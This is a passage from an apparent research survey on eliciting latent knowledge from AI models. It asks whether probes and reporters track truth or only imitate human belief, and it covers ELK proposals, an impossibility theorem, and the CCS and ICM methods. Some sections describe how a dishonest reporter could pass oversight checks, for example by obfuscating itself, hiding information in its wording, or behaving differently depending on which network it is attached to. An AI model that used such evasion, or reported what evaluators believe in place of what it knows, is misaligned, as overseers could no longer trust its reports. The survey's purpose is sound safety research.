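Beliefs also changed during reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So before a model starts reasoning, it doesn't always have one fixed belief that a probe could read.

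These results make it more reasonable to treat a capable model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief, as the MASK benchmark does, but they don't show that the belief is the model's best estimate of the truth. The method could detect a model that says one thing and acts on another. It couldn't detect a model that consistently imitated a doctor, because that model would state the doctor's probability and make the doctor's decisions, and a single number would predict its outputs just as well. The prompts also gave the models no reason to hide what they believed.

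### Truth or common acceptance

Probes may also detect what people believe rather than what is true. Marks and Tegmark write that they can't distinguish truth from features such as "commonly believed" because the statements they use are uncontroversial. Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture the overlap between truth and widely accepted belief. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) suggests that a probe might instead detect whether a person mentioned in the text would believe a statement.

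The arithmetic results rule out the simplest version of this worry, that a probe measures how often people make a statement. Probes work on the addition problems in the quirky datasets, which use numbers up to 9,999, and most sums of numbers that large have probably never appeared in a model's training text. But a probe could still be measuring what people would accept after checking, since anyone with a calculator would accept the correct sum.

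To separate truth from acceptance, researchers need statements in all four cells of this table.

| | Most people accept it | Most people reject it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France | A day on Mercury is longer than its year |
| False | Lightning never strikes the same place twice | Denver is in Vietnam |

Most truth probes are trained on the top left and bottom right cells, where truth and common acceptance give the same label. Applying such a probe to the other two cells, without further training, can help show which feature it detects. An AUROC near 1 would suggest that it detects truth, and one near 0 would suggest common acceptance. An intermediate value would be hard to interpret, since the probe might combine the two features or detect neither.

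The test is fair only if the model knows the true answer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes training probes on correct labels as if the model knew them, and argues that probes also need a third category, "neither", for statements that the model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts. Without that category, a model that never learned how long Mercury's day is would count as evidence for common acceptance. Researchers could first use Smolin and Wilder's method to find statements on which a model's decisions reveal the right belief. A model might repeat the saying about lightning but still advise someone not to shelter where lightning has just struck.

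Existing results cover parts of this test. In GENIES, the difference in averages did no better than chance on common misconceptions, but GENIES used a model from 2023 and trained on instructions and responses instead of plain facts. The failure on sycophantic lies is more recent and more worrying, because the model's answer is what a particular person would like to hear. Ying and colleagues also found that turning a base model into a chat model moves these lies further from other kinds of falsehood in the activations. A probe developed on base models may therefore be least reliable on the models that people use.

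Even a clear result on popular misconceptions would rule out only imitation of the general public. To separate truth from what experts accept, researchers would need statements that experts get wrong and the model gets right, and a way to confirm that the experts are wrong.

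## Which predictor training should favour in theory

If a truthful predictor and a human-imitating one fit the training data equally well, the inductive bias of training determines which one is learned. Several researchers have tried to work out which one that bias should favour, mostly by comparing how complicated the predictors are and how much computation they need.

### The description length of each predictor

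One measure of complexity is description length, the number of bits it takes to specify something. For predictors that answer yes-or-no questions, the total includes the bits needed to list the training questions on which the predictor contradicts the label:

Total = bits for the predictor + bits for the exceptions

The predictor with the smaller total describes the labels more compactly. In the corresponding prior, each extra bit halves a predictor's probability, so a predictor that is 10 bits shorter starts out 1,024 times as probable. Gradient descent does not calculate description lengths, but Christiano and colleagues mention that weight decay, which keeps parameters small, and early stopping might penalize complexity in a similar way.

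The argument for the truthful predictor is that the network has already computed what happened, so a reporter only has to find each human concept in the network's activations. A human-imitating reporter uses little of that computation and needs a model of how a person would interpret the footage. Christiano and colleagues point out that the truthful reporter's advantage should be larger if developers train a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as where the diamond is. A truthful reporter then has to translate only a few concepts, while an imitator still needs most of the human's model because a person's belief about the diamond depends on beliefs about thieves, cameras and doors.

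This argument is weaker for a language model, because pretraining has already taught the network to predict what people say, so the reporter only has to find the existing model of a person. Translating the AI's concepts into human ones can also take many steps. Christiano and colleagues imagine a video model that thinks in terms of fundamental physics and a reporter that has to say how many people are in the room. The reporter must work up from fields to atoms, molecules and solid bodies before it can start counting people. They admit that the example is unrealistic, but they expect other mismatches between human and machine concepts to have the same effect. *ELK Proposal* describes the resulting asymmetry, in which translation probably gets harder as the AI becomes more sophisticated, while the difficulty of imitating a person stays fixed.

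The table shows how the result depends on these quantities. The numbers are invented, and they exclude the step of putting a conclusion into words because both predictors need it.

| Situation | Truthful: bits for translation | Human-imitating: bits for the person | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small video model that knows nothing about people | 2,000 | 50,000 | Truthful |
| Huge video model with unfamiliar concepts | 200,000 | 50,000 | Human-imitating |
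| Language model, familiar subject | 100 | 500 | Truthful |
| Language model, unfamiliar concepts | 2,000 | 500 | Human-imitating |

A few bad labels can also change the result. If the labelers share a false belief that makes 50 of 10,000 labels wrong, listing those exceptions takes about 450 bits. On the familiar subject, this raises the truthful predictor's total from 100 to 550 bits, and the imitating predictor becomes the shorter one to describe.

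Nobody has measured how long a description each predictor actually needs, but work on linear probes offers limited evidence. A probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B can separate simple true statements from false ones with 4,096 weights, compared with the model's 8 billion parameters. Translation therefore seems to need only a short description for simple facts. But a direction that tracked what people commonly accept would have the same number of weights, so this doesn't favour either predictor. If hard questions need additional translation rules, those rules would lengthen the reporter's description without improving its fit to the labels on easy training questions.

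### Penalties on complexity and computation time

Developers can add their own bias by penalizing some property of the reporter during training. Christiano and colleagues studied such penalties using a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it would fail. The builder loses if the case is plausible, even if unlikely. Christiano and colleagues assume perfect labels, so training favours the reporter with the lower penalty.

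A penalty on complexity fails to favour the truthful reporter when the video model is so large and unfamiliar that translating its inferences takes more bits to specify than imitating a human. A penalty on computation time is more promising, because an imitator has to reconstruct the human's whole understanding of the scene to answer even one question, while a truthful reporter can look up what the video model has already inferred. As the video model grows, the truthful reporter may have more to look up, but it can also reuse more of the model's inferences.

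The breaker replies that the training questions may not require much inference. If a person's conclusions about the training scenes are quick to calculate, imitation takes a fixed and modest amount of computation. A truthful reporter that must consult a network with 10¹³ variables may take longer. Harder scenes would help only if they slowed the imitator more than the truthful reporter. An encrypted message, for example, would not help, because neither predictor could decode it. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a dataset that gives the truthful reporter a large enough speed advantage, and they call this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones.

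They also considered penalizing reporters for using results that the video model computes late. An imitator needs the predicted footage, which the model computes last, whereas a truthful reporter can answer as soon as the model has computed that the diamond is gone. For example, if a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips, the imitator has to wait until the model has predicted the rip, because only then would a viewer realize what happened.

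But sometimes the model can predict a person's belief before it can predict the truth. Suppose a competent thief first hacks the camera so that it always shows the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the hack, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already clear that viewers will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that a person will think so. If this shortcut ever helps on the training scenes, training can select it.

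### Reporters that work with only one model

A truthful reporter depends on how one particular network stores information. To check for the diamond, it might test whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give meaningless answers in a network that stored other things there. An imitator needs only the actions and the footage, so it would work with any video model that represents these in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing a reporter in proportion to the logarithm of the number of video models with which it gives plausible answers.

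An imitator can avoid this penalty by checking which network it is attached to. If the network is the one from training, it answers as a person would, and otherwise it outputs gibberish. It then works with only one network, which gives it the best possible score on this penalty. The check makes the reporter more complex because it must include a description of the expected network, but that description can be short even if the network is enormous. For example, a physics simulation may track a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. Translation could still be long and slow in such a case, so an imitator with this check could score better than a translator on all three penalties.

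### The obfuscated human simulator and the 2022 prizes

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better proposals. It received 197 and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honorable mentions.

Some of the proposals tried to recognize an imitator from its activations. A reporter that predicts people's answers should be easy to adapt for other predictions about people, such as how confident they would be. Developers could therefore train a second model to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations, and penalize the reporter if the second model succeeds.

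The counterexample is an obfuscated human simulator, which is a scrambled version of a human-imitating predictor. It gives the same answers as the unscrambled version, but recovering a usable model of a person from it is harder than training one from scratch. As an extreme case, the Alignment Research Center mentions indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling programs. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart. Many researchers consider such a method plausible, but simpler kinds of scrambling would be enough here. Scrambling makes the imitator longer and slower, but if imitation starts out much simpler and faster than translation, the scrambled imitator can still do better on length and speed combined. Scrambling would also defeat the strategy of penalizing reporters that developers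 could easily adapt to many video models.

The table gives four other families of proposals.

| Proposal | Why it should favor truth | How an imitator could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the video model's internal state | Different events can produce identical footage | Use the internal state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the footage |
| Reward answers that help another AI | True answers contain useful information | Hide information in the wording, or in invented answers to questions nobody can check |
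| Penalize abrupt changes between similar situations | If a thief raises a fake screen slightly faster, it may suddenly become invisible to viewers, but the diamond is gone either way | Rely on internal states that are similar although the events differ, like two sentences that differ only by "not" |
| Compress the internal state before the reporter sees it | The compressor can discard the details needed to predict a viewer's belief | Have the compressor imitate the viewer and pass on only the conclusions |

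Another family of proposals is closer to easy-to-hard generalization. Developers would train a series of increasingly capable video models, each with its own reporter, and penalize only the difference between one reporter and the next. The first model is simple enough that truthful reporting is the easiest solution, and each later reporter needs only a small update to stay truthful. The Alignment Research Center connects this to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because becoming dishonest would take a larger update.

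This can fail if a model acquires a completely new way of predicting the world. Its reporter would then have to learn a second dictionary to translate the new representations, and imitating people on everything represented that way may take a smaller update. The reporter would then give truthful answers about some of what the model represents and repeat human opinion about the rest. Good results on familiar kinds of questions would therefore be poor evidence that the same model answers unfamiliar kinds truthfully.

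Other entrants suggested training on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping the model would extrapolate to the truth. But a model trained on evaluators 1 to 10, ranked by carefulness, might learn to imitate evaluator 15, who is more careful than anyone in the training data but can still miss a well-hidden theft. Success at each step on Christiano's scale of difficulty may likewise mean only that the model imitates better and better judges.

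*ELK Proposal* tries to make translation useful to the AI itself. It places a fixed model of a human mind in the middle of the AI's computation, so the AI has to do part of its thinking by passing its current state through an encoder to the human model and reading back the result. An encoder that only simulated what a viewer would conclude would waste this thinking time, while an honest description of the situation would let the human model do useful work. But the encoder could also get useful work from the human model by showing it the views from several imaginary cameras. These views would be accurate on the training scenes, but a sufficiently clever thief could fool cameras in those positions too. *ELK Proposal* gives a 90 percent probability that no simple design avoids every counterexample.

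Most of these counterexamples assume that imitation is much simpler and faster than translation. They describe predictors that would score well, but don't show that gradient descent is likely to find them. The counterexamples therefore show that no penalty proposed so far guarantees a truthful predictor, which is the standard the Alignment Research Center had set, but they give little evidence about how often training would produce an imitator. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were no longer sure that the problem had any fundamental difficulty beyond the technical faults of particular methods. Christiano gave about even odds that there is a method that works in every case.

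### Reporters that reason for themselves

On one diagnosis, the fault in a "human simulator" is that the reporter works out its answers from the footage by itself instead of reading what the video model has inferred. The term suggests a reporter that has learned to please people, but this reporter need not represent anyone's opinion. It may reason much as a person does because such reasoning is enough for the training scenes. It would then miss a sophisticated theft because it could not detect one, not because it prefers the answer a viewer would give.

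If this diagnosis is right, accuracy on hard questions is more informative than the case for imitation suggests. A reporter that learned to reason only from easy questions should fail on hard ones. Llama-2-70b answered college questions with knowledge from pretraining, so it does not have the diagnosed fault, at least on those questions.

However, a reporter that uses the network's knowledge may use the wrong part of it. The video model in the vault example was trained on camera footage and mainly represents diamonds, doors and thieves. A language model is trained on human writing, so it also represents what chemists would say about a reaction. A reporter could read that information as directly as the model's own conclusion about the reaction. High accuracy on hard questions is therefore evidence that a reporter is not self-reliant, but it does not distinguish a truthful predictor from one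 that reports what experts would say.

Researchers could test for self-reliance by keeping the easy training questions fixed and attaching the same kind of reporter to models with more or less knowledge. Accuracy on hard questions should rise with the model's knowledge if the reporter reads from the model, and hardly change if the reporter works out the answers itself. The test would be easiest to interpret with a small reporter on a frozen network, since fine-tuning a whole language model leaves no clear boundary between the reporter and the rest of the model.

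### Asking a person when hypotheses disagree

A learner could keep every plausible hypothesis and ask for help when their predictions differ, instead of relying on inductive bias to choose one. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls this problem inductive ambiguity identification. It illustrates the problem with an old parable about a neural network that the US Army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in the training pictures stood in sunshine and all the American tanks under clouds, so the network learned to recognize the weather. A better learner would notice that "Soviet" and "sunny" both fit the training labels, find a picture of an American tank in sunshine, and ask someone to label it. The label "American" would rule out the weather hypothesis.

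*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2017 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains a formal version called "Knows What It Knows" learning. For each new input, the learner must either estimate the probability of a positive label or output "don't know". It fails if an estimate is off by more than a set tolerance *ε*. When it outputs "don't know", it receives a label and can discard hypotheses that fit badly. A simple strategy is to output "don't know" whenever the estimates of two remaining hypotheses differ by more than *ε*. This succeeds with high probability, without requesting too many labels, if the true hypothesis belongs to a small finite set or a simple class of linear functions.

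The method finds exactly the questions that distinguish a truthful predictor from a human-imitating one, but the person answers those questions wrongly. Suppose two hypotheses remain about how people will label the question of whether lightning can strike the same place twice. If the labels are true, the probability of "yes" is 95 percent. If they reflect popular opinion, it is 10 percent. Because the hypotheses disagree, the learner asks a person, who believes the saying that lightning never strikes twice and answers "no". That answer is 18 times as probable under the second hypothesis (90 percent against 5). If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the second now has a probability of about 95 percent, which favours imitating popular opinion.

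Training is working correctly when it selects a predictor that imitates humans. In MIRI's example of a classifier for pictures of cats, the correct answer is defined as the probability that a person would label the picture a cat, so imitation is the true hypothesis by that standard.

Getting labels from someone who knows more about what happened would help. Christiano and colleagues considered having one person operate the vault and try to fool another who is watching. If the operator finds a few of a hundred possible weaknesses in the camera's software and exploits number 9, an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the hack. The operator's labels would therefore penalize a predictor that imitates this observer, but not one that imitates a tireless observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. The second predictor would still miss an attack based on physics that no human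 understands.

Developers can still use disagreement between hypotheses as a warning if they don't resolve it with an unreliable label. They could reject every plan for the vault unless all the surviving reporters agree that the diamond will be safe. If one of those reporters is truthful, this rule would block any plan it identifies as losing the diamond, however well the plan fools people. But developers would also reject many good plans, because many useless hypotheses fit any finite training set, and for nearly every plan some of them would report that the diamond is unsafe.

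To make the warnings useful, developers would have to drop the less plausible hypotheses, which could remove the truthful one. If the truthful hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than imitation, its prior probability is about a millionth of imitation's. A learner that kept only hypotheses at least a thousandth as probable as the most probable one would drop the truthful hypothesis and detect no ambiguity. The Alignment Research Center makes a similar point about training several reporters and requiring them to agree. This can work only if at least one of them is truthful, and getting one truthful reporter would solve most of the problem.

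The guarantees are also far from covering modern networks. Taylor and colleagues observe that most existing methods assume either a very simple set of hypotheses or test data that resemble the training data. They also observe that neural networks are often confident when they should be uncertain.

### The impossibility theorem of 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the original argument about the two predictors into a theorem. It represents training with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows show what affects what. Some variables describe the world, others are the agent's decisions, and one is the reward. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent can observe that variable when it decides.

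One of their examples is a model that judges whether pieces of code are correct. Let *Y* be the true answer, *D* the model's answer, and *E* the answer that a human engineer thinks is right. The reward depends on *D* and *E*:

Reward = 1 if *D* = *E*, and 0 otherwise

When the engineer can see whether the code is correct, *E* always equals *Y*. When the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, *Y* is latent, meaning hidden from the person giving the feedback, so no reward can depend on it directly.

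Friedl and colleagues define honesty by the agent's own model of the world, which may differ from the real one. If the agent has observed *o*, the answer *y* is honest when

P_agent(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P_agent(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible answer *ŷ*

An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. An agent that considers a piece of code 70 percent likely to be correct is honest if it says "correct", even if the code later fails. They call an answer "truthful" only if it matches the world, so the truthful predictor, which is defined by what a model knows, corresponds to their honest agent. They also prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that has enough information to determine the answer and is capable enough to use that information.

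The first result about training concerns learnable mistakes. An evaluator's mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose an engineer wrongly approves a certain kind of code 40 percent of the time, and the agent can't tell when this will happen. These mistakes aren't learnable, because answering "incorrect" still earns the reward more often. At 60 percent they are learnable, because "correct" earns it more often. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward. If an evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent gives the evaluator's answer and is dishonest. Real models need not reach this limit. In the weak-to-strong experiments, students failed to copy many of their teachers' errors, although copying them would have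 lowered their loss.

The impossibility theorem covers the case where the evaluator is always right in training but makes mistakes in some other situation. It states that if a training method is indifferent between all agents that earn the highest reward in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The proof has three steps:

1. Define one goal that rewards the best guess about *Y* and another that rewards matching *E*. In training, the evaluator is always right, so the same behavior is optimal for both.
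2. Take an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in every situation. It earns the highest reward in training, so an indifferent method may produce it.
3. In a situation where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer although it knows a better one.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if it may produce either one "for all the developers know". Gradient descent on a particular network may strongly favour one of them, so the theorem applies only as long as developers can't show that it does. The theorem would not cover a method if developers could prove that truthful reporting is always easier to learn, or if they added a penalty that reliably selects it. The theorem shows that correct feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty by itself. It doesn't show that honest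 training is impossible, or even that imitation is likely.

Several other assumptions make the agent's task easier than it would be in practice. The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, every question refers clearly to one of those variables, and the agent is never wrong about what it observes. These assumptions exclude the mismatch between human and machine concepts that makes translation difficult in Christiano and colleagues' examples. Imitation can therefore arise without that mismatch, although the mismatch could make it more likely.

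### Evidence from hard questions

The theorem can still apply when a predictor is highly accurate on hard questions. It applies if even one possible evaluator is right on every question tested and wrong on some other question. Whoever wrote a correct answer key meets the first of these conditions.

Experiments can instead challenge the assumption of indifference by showing what a training method tends to produce. Researchers need disagreement questions to which they know the true answers, in many different subjects. Suppose they train 100 models on easy questions, each in a different subject, and every model answers truthfully where the people who wrote its labels would be wrong. If the subjects are independent and representative, a failure rate above 3 percent would be unlikely, since even at 3 percent the chance of seeing no failures would be only about 5 percent. The theorem would still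 be true, but the bad outcome it allows would be improbable. The weak point is the assumption that the subjects are representative, because the sample can't include questions to which nobody knows the answer, and translation may be much harder on those.

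## Whether signals beyond easy labels can separate the two

Correct labels on easy questions fit a truthful predictor and a human-imitating one equally well, so a developer who wants the truthful one needs more information. Unlabeled hard questions might provide it. True statements never contradict one another, so a method can look for a consistent set of answers even if nobody knows which answers are right. Developers could also tell the model what they know about their labelers, such as how easily each one is fooled.

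### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of the first kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's activations for both texts. It then subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. This removes what would otherwise be the most obvious difference between the two texts, their last word.

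A linear probe turns the activations into probabilities that each text is true, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average over all questions of

L = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second measures confidence and keeps the probe from giving every text a probability of 0.5. The table shows the calculation for the question of whether lightning can strike the same place twice.

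| Probe | *p*⁺ ("Yes") | *p*⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans toward the truth | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Certain of the truth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain of the popular saying | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show the problem. Someone who believes that lightning never strikes twice also denies that it can, so a probe that tracks this person's beliefs has zero loss. The beliefs don't have to be very coherent, because the loss compares each answer only with its own negation, not with answers to other questions.

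A probe that is certain and wrong about everything also has zero loss, so the CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, which requires correct labels. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could settle this without labels. This is presumably because "A and B" can't be true more often than A alone, but a consistent person's beliefs also follow this rule.

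"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks including judging film reviews and finishing stories. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2 percent after an adjustment for any preference for one answer over the other, and probes trained on correct labels averaged 83.7 percent.

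In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to try to make models give more wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, which suggests that CCS can find correct answers that a model does not give. But correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had much the same effect on UnifiedQA, so its accuracy may have dropped because the added text was unfamiliar rather than because it was imitating mistakes.

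### Probes that found a character's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the flaw is general. Suppose *h* is any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question *q*, and the probe outputs *p*⁺ = *h*(*q*) and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*(*q*). The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The rule *h* could be the truth, popular opinion, or whether the question contains an even number of letters. The theorem does not establish which rule a probe will learn, or even that a linear probe can express all of them. As with easy labels, which rule the probe learns depends on inductive bias.

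To see what probes learn in practice, they added distracting features to prompts, mainly using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They first ended each film-review prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The simpler methods sorted the reviews by the random word, as did many CCS probes, depending on their random starting weights.

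Next they added a character called Alice, whose opinion of each review was also random. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies, and then asked what the model itself thought. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the answer at the end of the text matched Alice's word, which would look like imitation.

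This explanation doesn't apply to a third experiment, because Alice doesn't state an opinion on the test question. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the solved examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company. The prompt explained that she gets those wrong on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, though they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so the same activations contained both her answer and the correct one. The two simpler methods mostly gave the correct answer.

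Labeled probes did better on the quirky models, where their outputs mostly still matched the truth when the name in the prompt changed from Alice to Bob. Some labels therefore seem to help, at least when the labeled questions include ones that the mistaken character would get wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model has only a few features that behave like truth, which people could list and choose from. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. They expect stricter consistency tests to rule out features like "Banana", but not the beliefs of simulated people. Labels on popular misconceptions could rule out most of these candidates, though not the opinion of the experts who supply the labels.

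The consistency term may contribute little. Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores consistency and finds the direction along which data vary most. When Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations, it was right 70.1 percent of the time, almost as often as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA and CCS agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would. CCS therefore seems to work when truth is the most prominent difference between the two texts. Under the familiar-feature hypothesis, the same is true of fine-tuning.

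*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average, so that features like "Banana" have less influence. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on arithmetic problems with a professor's opinion in the prompt, it did not noticeably improve accuracy.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, require more than consistency between a statement and its negation. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a complete set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. A set *D* of questions *xᵢ* with labels *yᵢ* gets the score

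U(*D*) = *α* Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labeled questions) − I(*D*)

The sum measures mutual predictability, I(*D*) counts contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between them. The contradiction check uses simple rules. For example, two different answers to one question cannot both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B is not better than A.

Suppose there are four claims: that lightning can strike the same place twice, that it can't, that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, and that the day is shorter. The probabilities in the table are invented, and *α* is 50, the value Wen and colleagues start with.

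| Labels | Probability of each label, given the other three | Predictability × *α* | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false (the facts) | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, true, false, true (popular belief) | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| True, false, false, true (a mixture) | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| All true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders, so the last row has four contradictions. It still has the best score, because a model can easily predict that the next label will be "true" when all the others are. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly. Among the consistent rows, the facts score higher than popular belief only because the model in this example finds them more predictable. If the 0.90 and 0.80 were swapped,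 ICM would choose popular belief.

Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the search starts with a few questions, typically eight, and labels them at random. At each step it picks a question, assigns the label to which the model gives the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by *d*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and declines. For a drop of 2 points, that probability is 82 percent at *T* = 10 and 14 percent at *T* = 1. Accepting some lower scores early on lets the search recover from a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell only moderately.

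The table compares the accuracy of CCS with that of Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned on labels from ICM or other sources. The model has 8 billion parameters for the arithmetic task and 70 billion for the misconceptions and chat responses.

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this arithmetic solution correct? (GSM8k) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
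| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which chat response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The TruthfulQA result is good evidence against the simplest kind of imitation, because many people answer its questions with a misconception. Without being given the correct labels, the 70-billion-parameter model reached the true answers about as often as a model trained on those labels. Popular belief was therefore not the most coherent way for it to label these claims. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ICM did moderately worse than training on the correct labels. However, the true answers may share a recognizable style, and an expert would know nearly all of them.

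On Alpaca, by contrast, ICM's 2.5-point advantage shows better agreement with people, and there may be no truth beyond their preferences to measure. The comparison model trained on one person's label per question, and the test counted the majority choice of four people as correct, so ICM predicted a group's preferences better than a single annotator's labels did.

Wen and colleagues also flipped some correct labels at random until the set was as accurate as ICM's. ICM's labels worked substantially better as examples in the prompt, so its errors seem to follow the model's understanding of the task rather than being random. That would help a developer who wants to find out what the model represents as true, but it would also make the errors harder to notice.

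### Guessing who wrote a blog post

The clearest case of ICM surpassing people is a task where one of two blog posts was written by a man and the other by a woman, and the goal is to pick the man's. The bloggers reported their own gender, so the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's judgment of the text. Five annotators hired by Wen and colleagues were right about 60 percent of the time on 100 test pairs. ICM reached 79.7 percent, and fine-tuning on correct labels reached 80.5. With 100 pairs, the human score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap is too large to be chance.

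If these scores apply to the same pairs, people were wrong on 40 of every 100 and ICM on about 20. Even if all of ICM's mistakes were on pairs that people also got wrong, it would have been right on about 20 of those 40. A predictor that imitated the annotators would have been right on none of them. The result rules out imitation of ordinary readers and shows that a model can, without any labels, surpass the people who would otherwise have labeled its data.

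But imitation of ordinary readers is a weak alternative explanation here. Their score of 60 percent may mean that they were mostly guessing, in which case their mistakes formed no shared belief that the model could have learned. Pretraining also gives a model direct practice at this task, because knowing who is writing helps it predict the next word. Imitation would be a more plausible explanation on a question like the one about lightning, where many people confidently write the same wrong answer. TruthfulQA has such questions, but the researchers already knew the answers to them.

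Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which the one containing the word "sun" always counted as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems made this preference more coherent than any other. ICM evidently finds truth about familiar subjects more easily than this private taste. For a complicated business plan, though, "would convince an expert" could be the more coherent reading of "good", and the developer would have no answer key to reveal the mistake.

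The method has also worked in training a chat assistant. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reports that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku did better with ICM than with human labels. In the later paper, an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet only matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding. Another reward model assigned those scores, so they measure approval rather than truth.

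### Stress tests with stronger distractions

Canavan and colleagues used their datasets with stronger distractions, unbalanced labels or unanswerable questions to test both unsupervised methods and training on easy questions. They gave each method unlabeled hard questions, labeled easy ones, or both. They used the correct labels for the hard questions only for scoring and for comparison methods. The models were base versions of Llama 3.1 and answered without writing out any reasoning.

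Their easy-trained method was a linear probe fitted to labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The unsupervised methods included CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some questions, receives its own labels as examples, and labels the questions again. This takes less compute than ICM, and Canavan and colleagues report that it produced labels of similar accuracy to ICM's. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues developed such baselines in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* to find out which parts of ICM matter.

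The first dataset consists of arithmetic problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt also says that a professor gave a certain answer, which matches one of the two solutions at random, so always choosing the professor's answer would be right half the time. Adding this remark lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra exclamation marks and question marks in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a switch to the past or future tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

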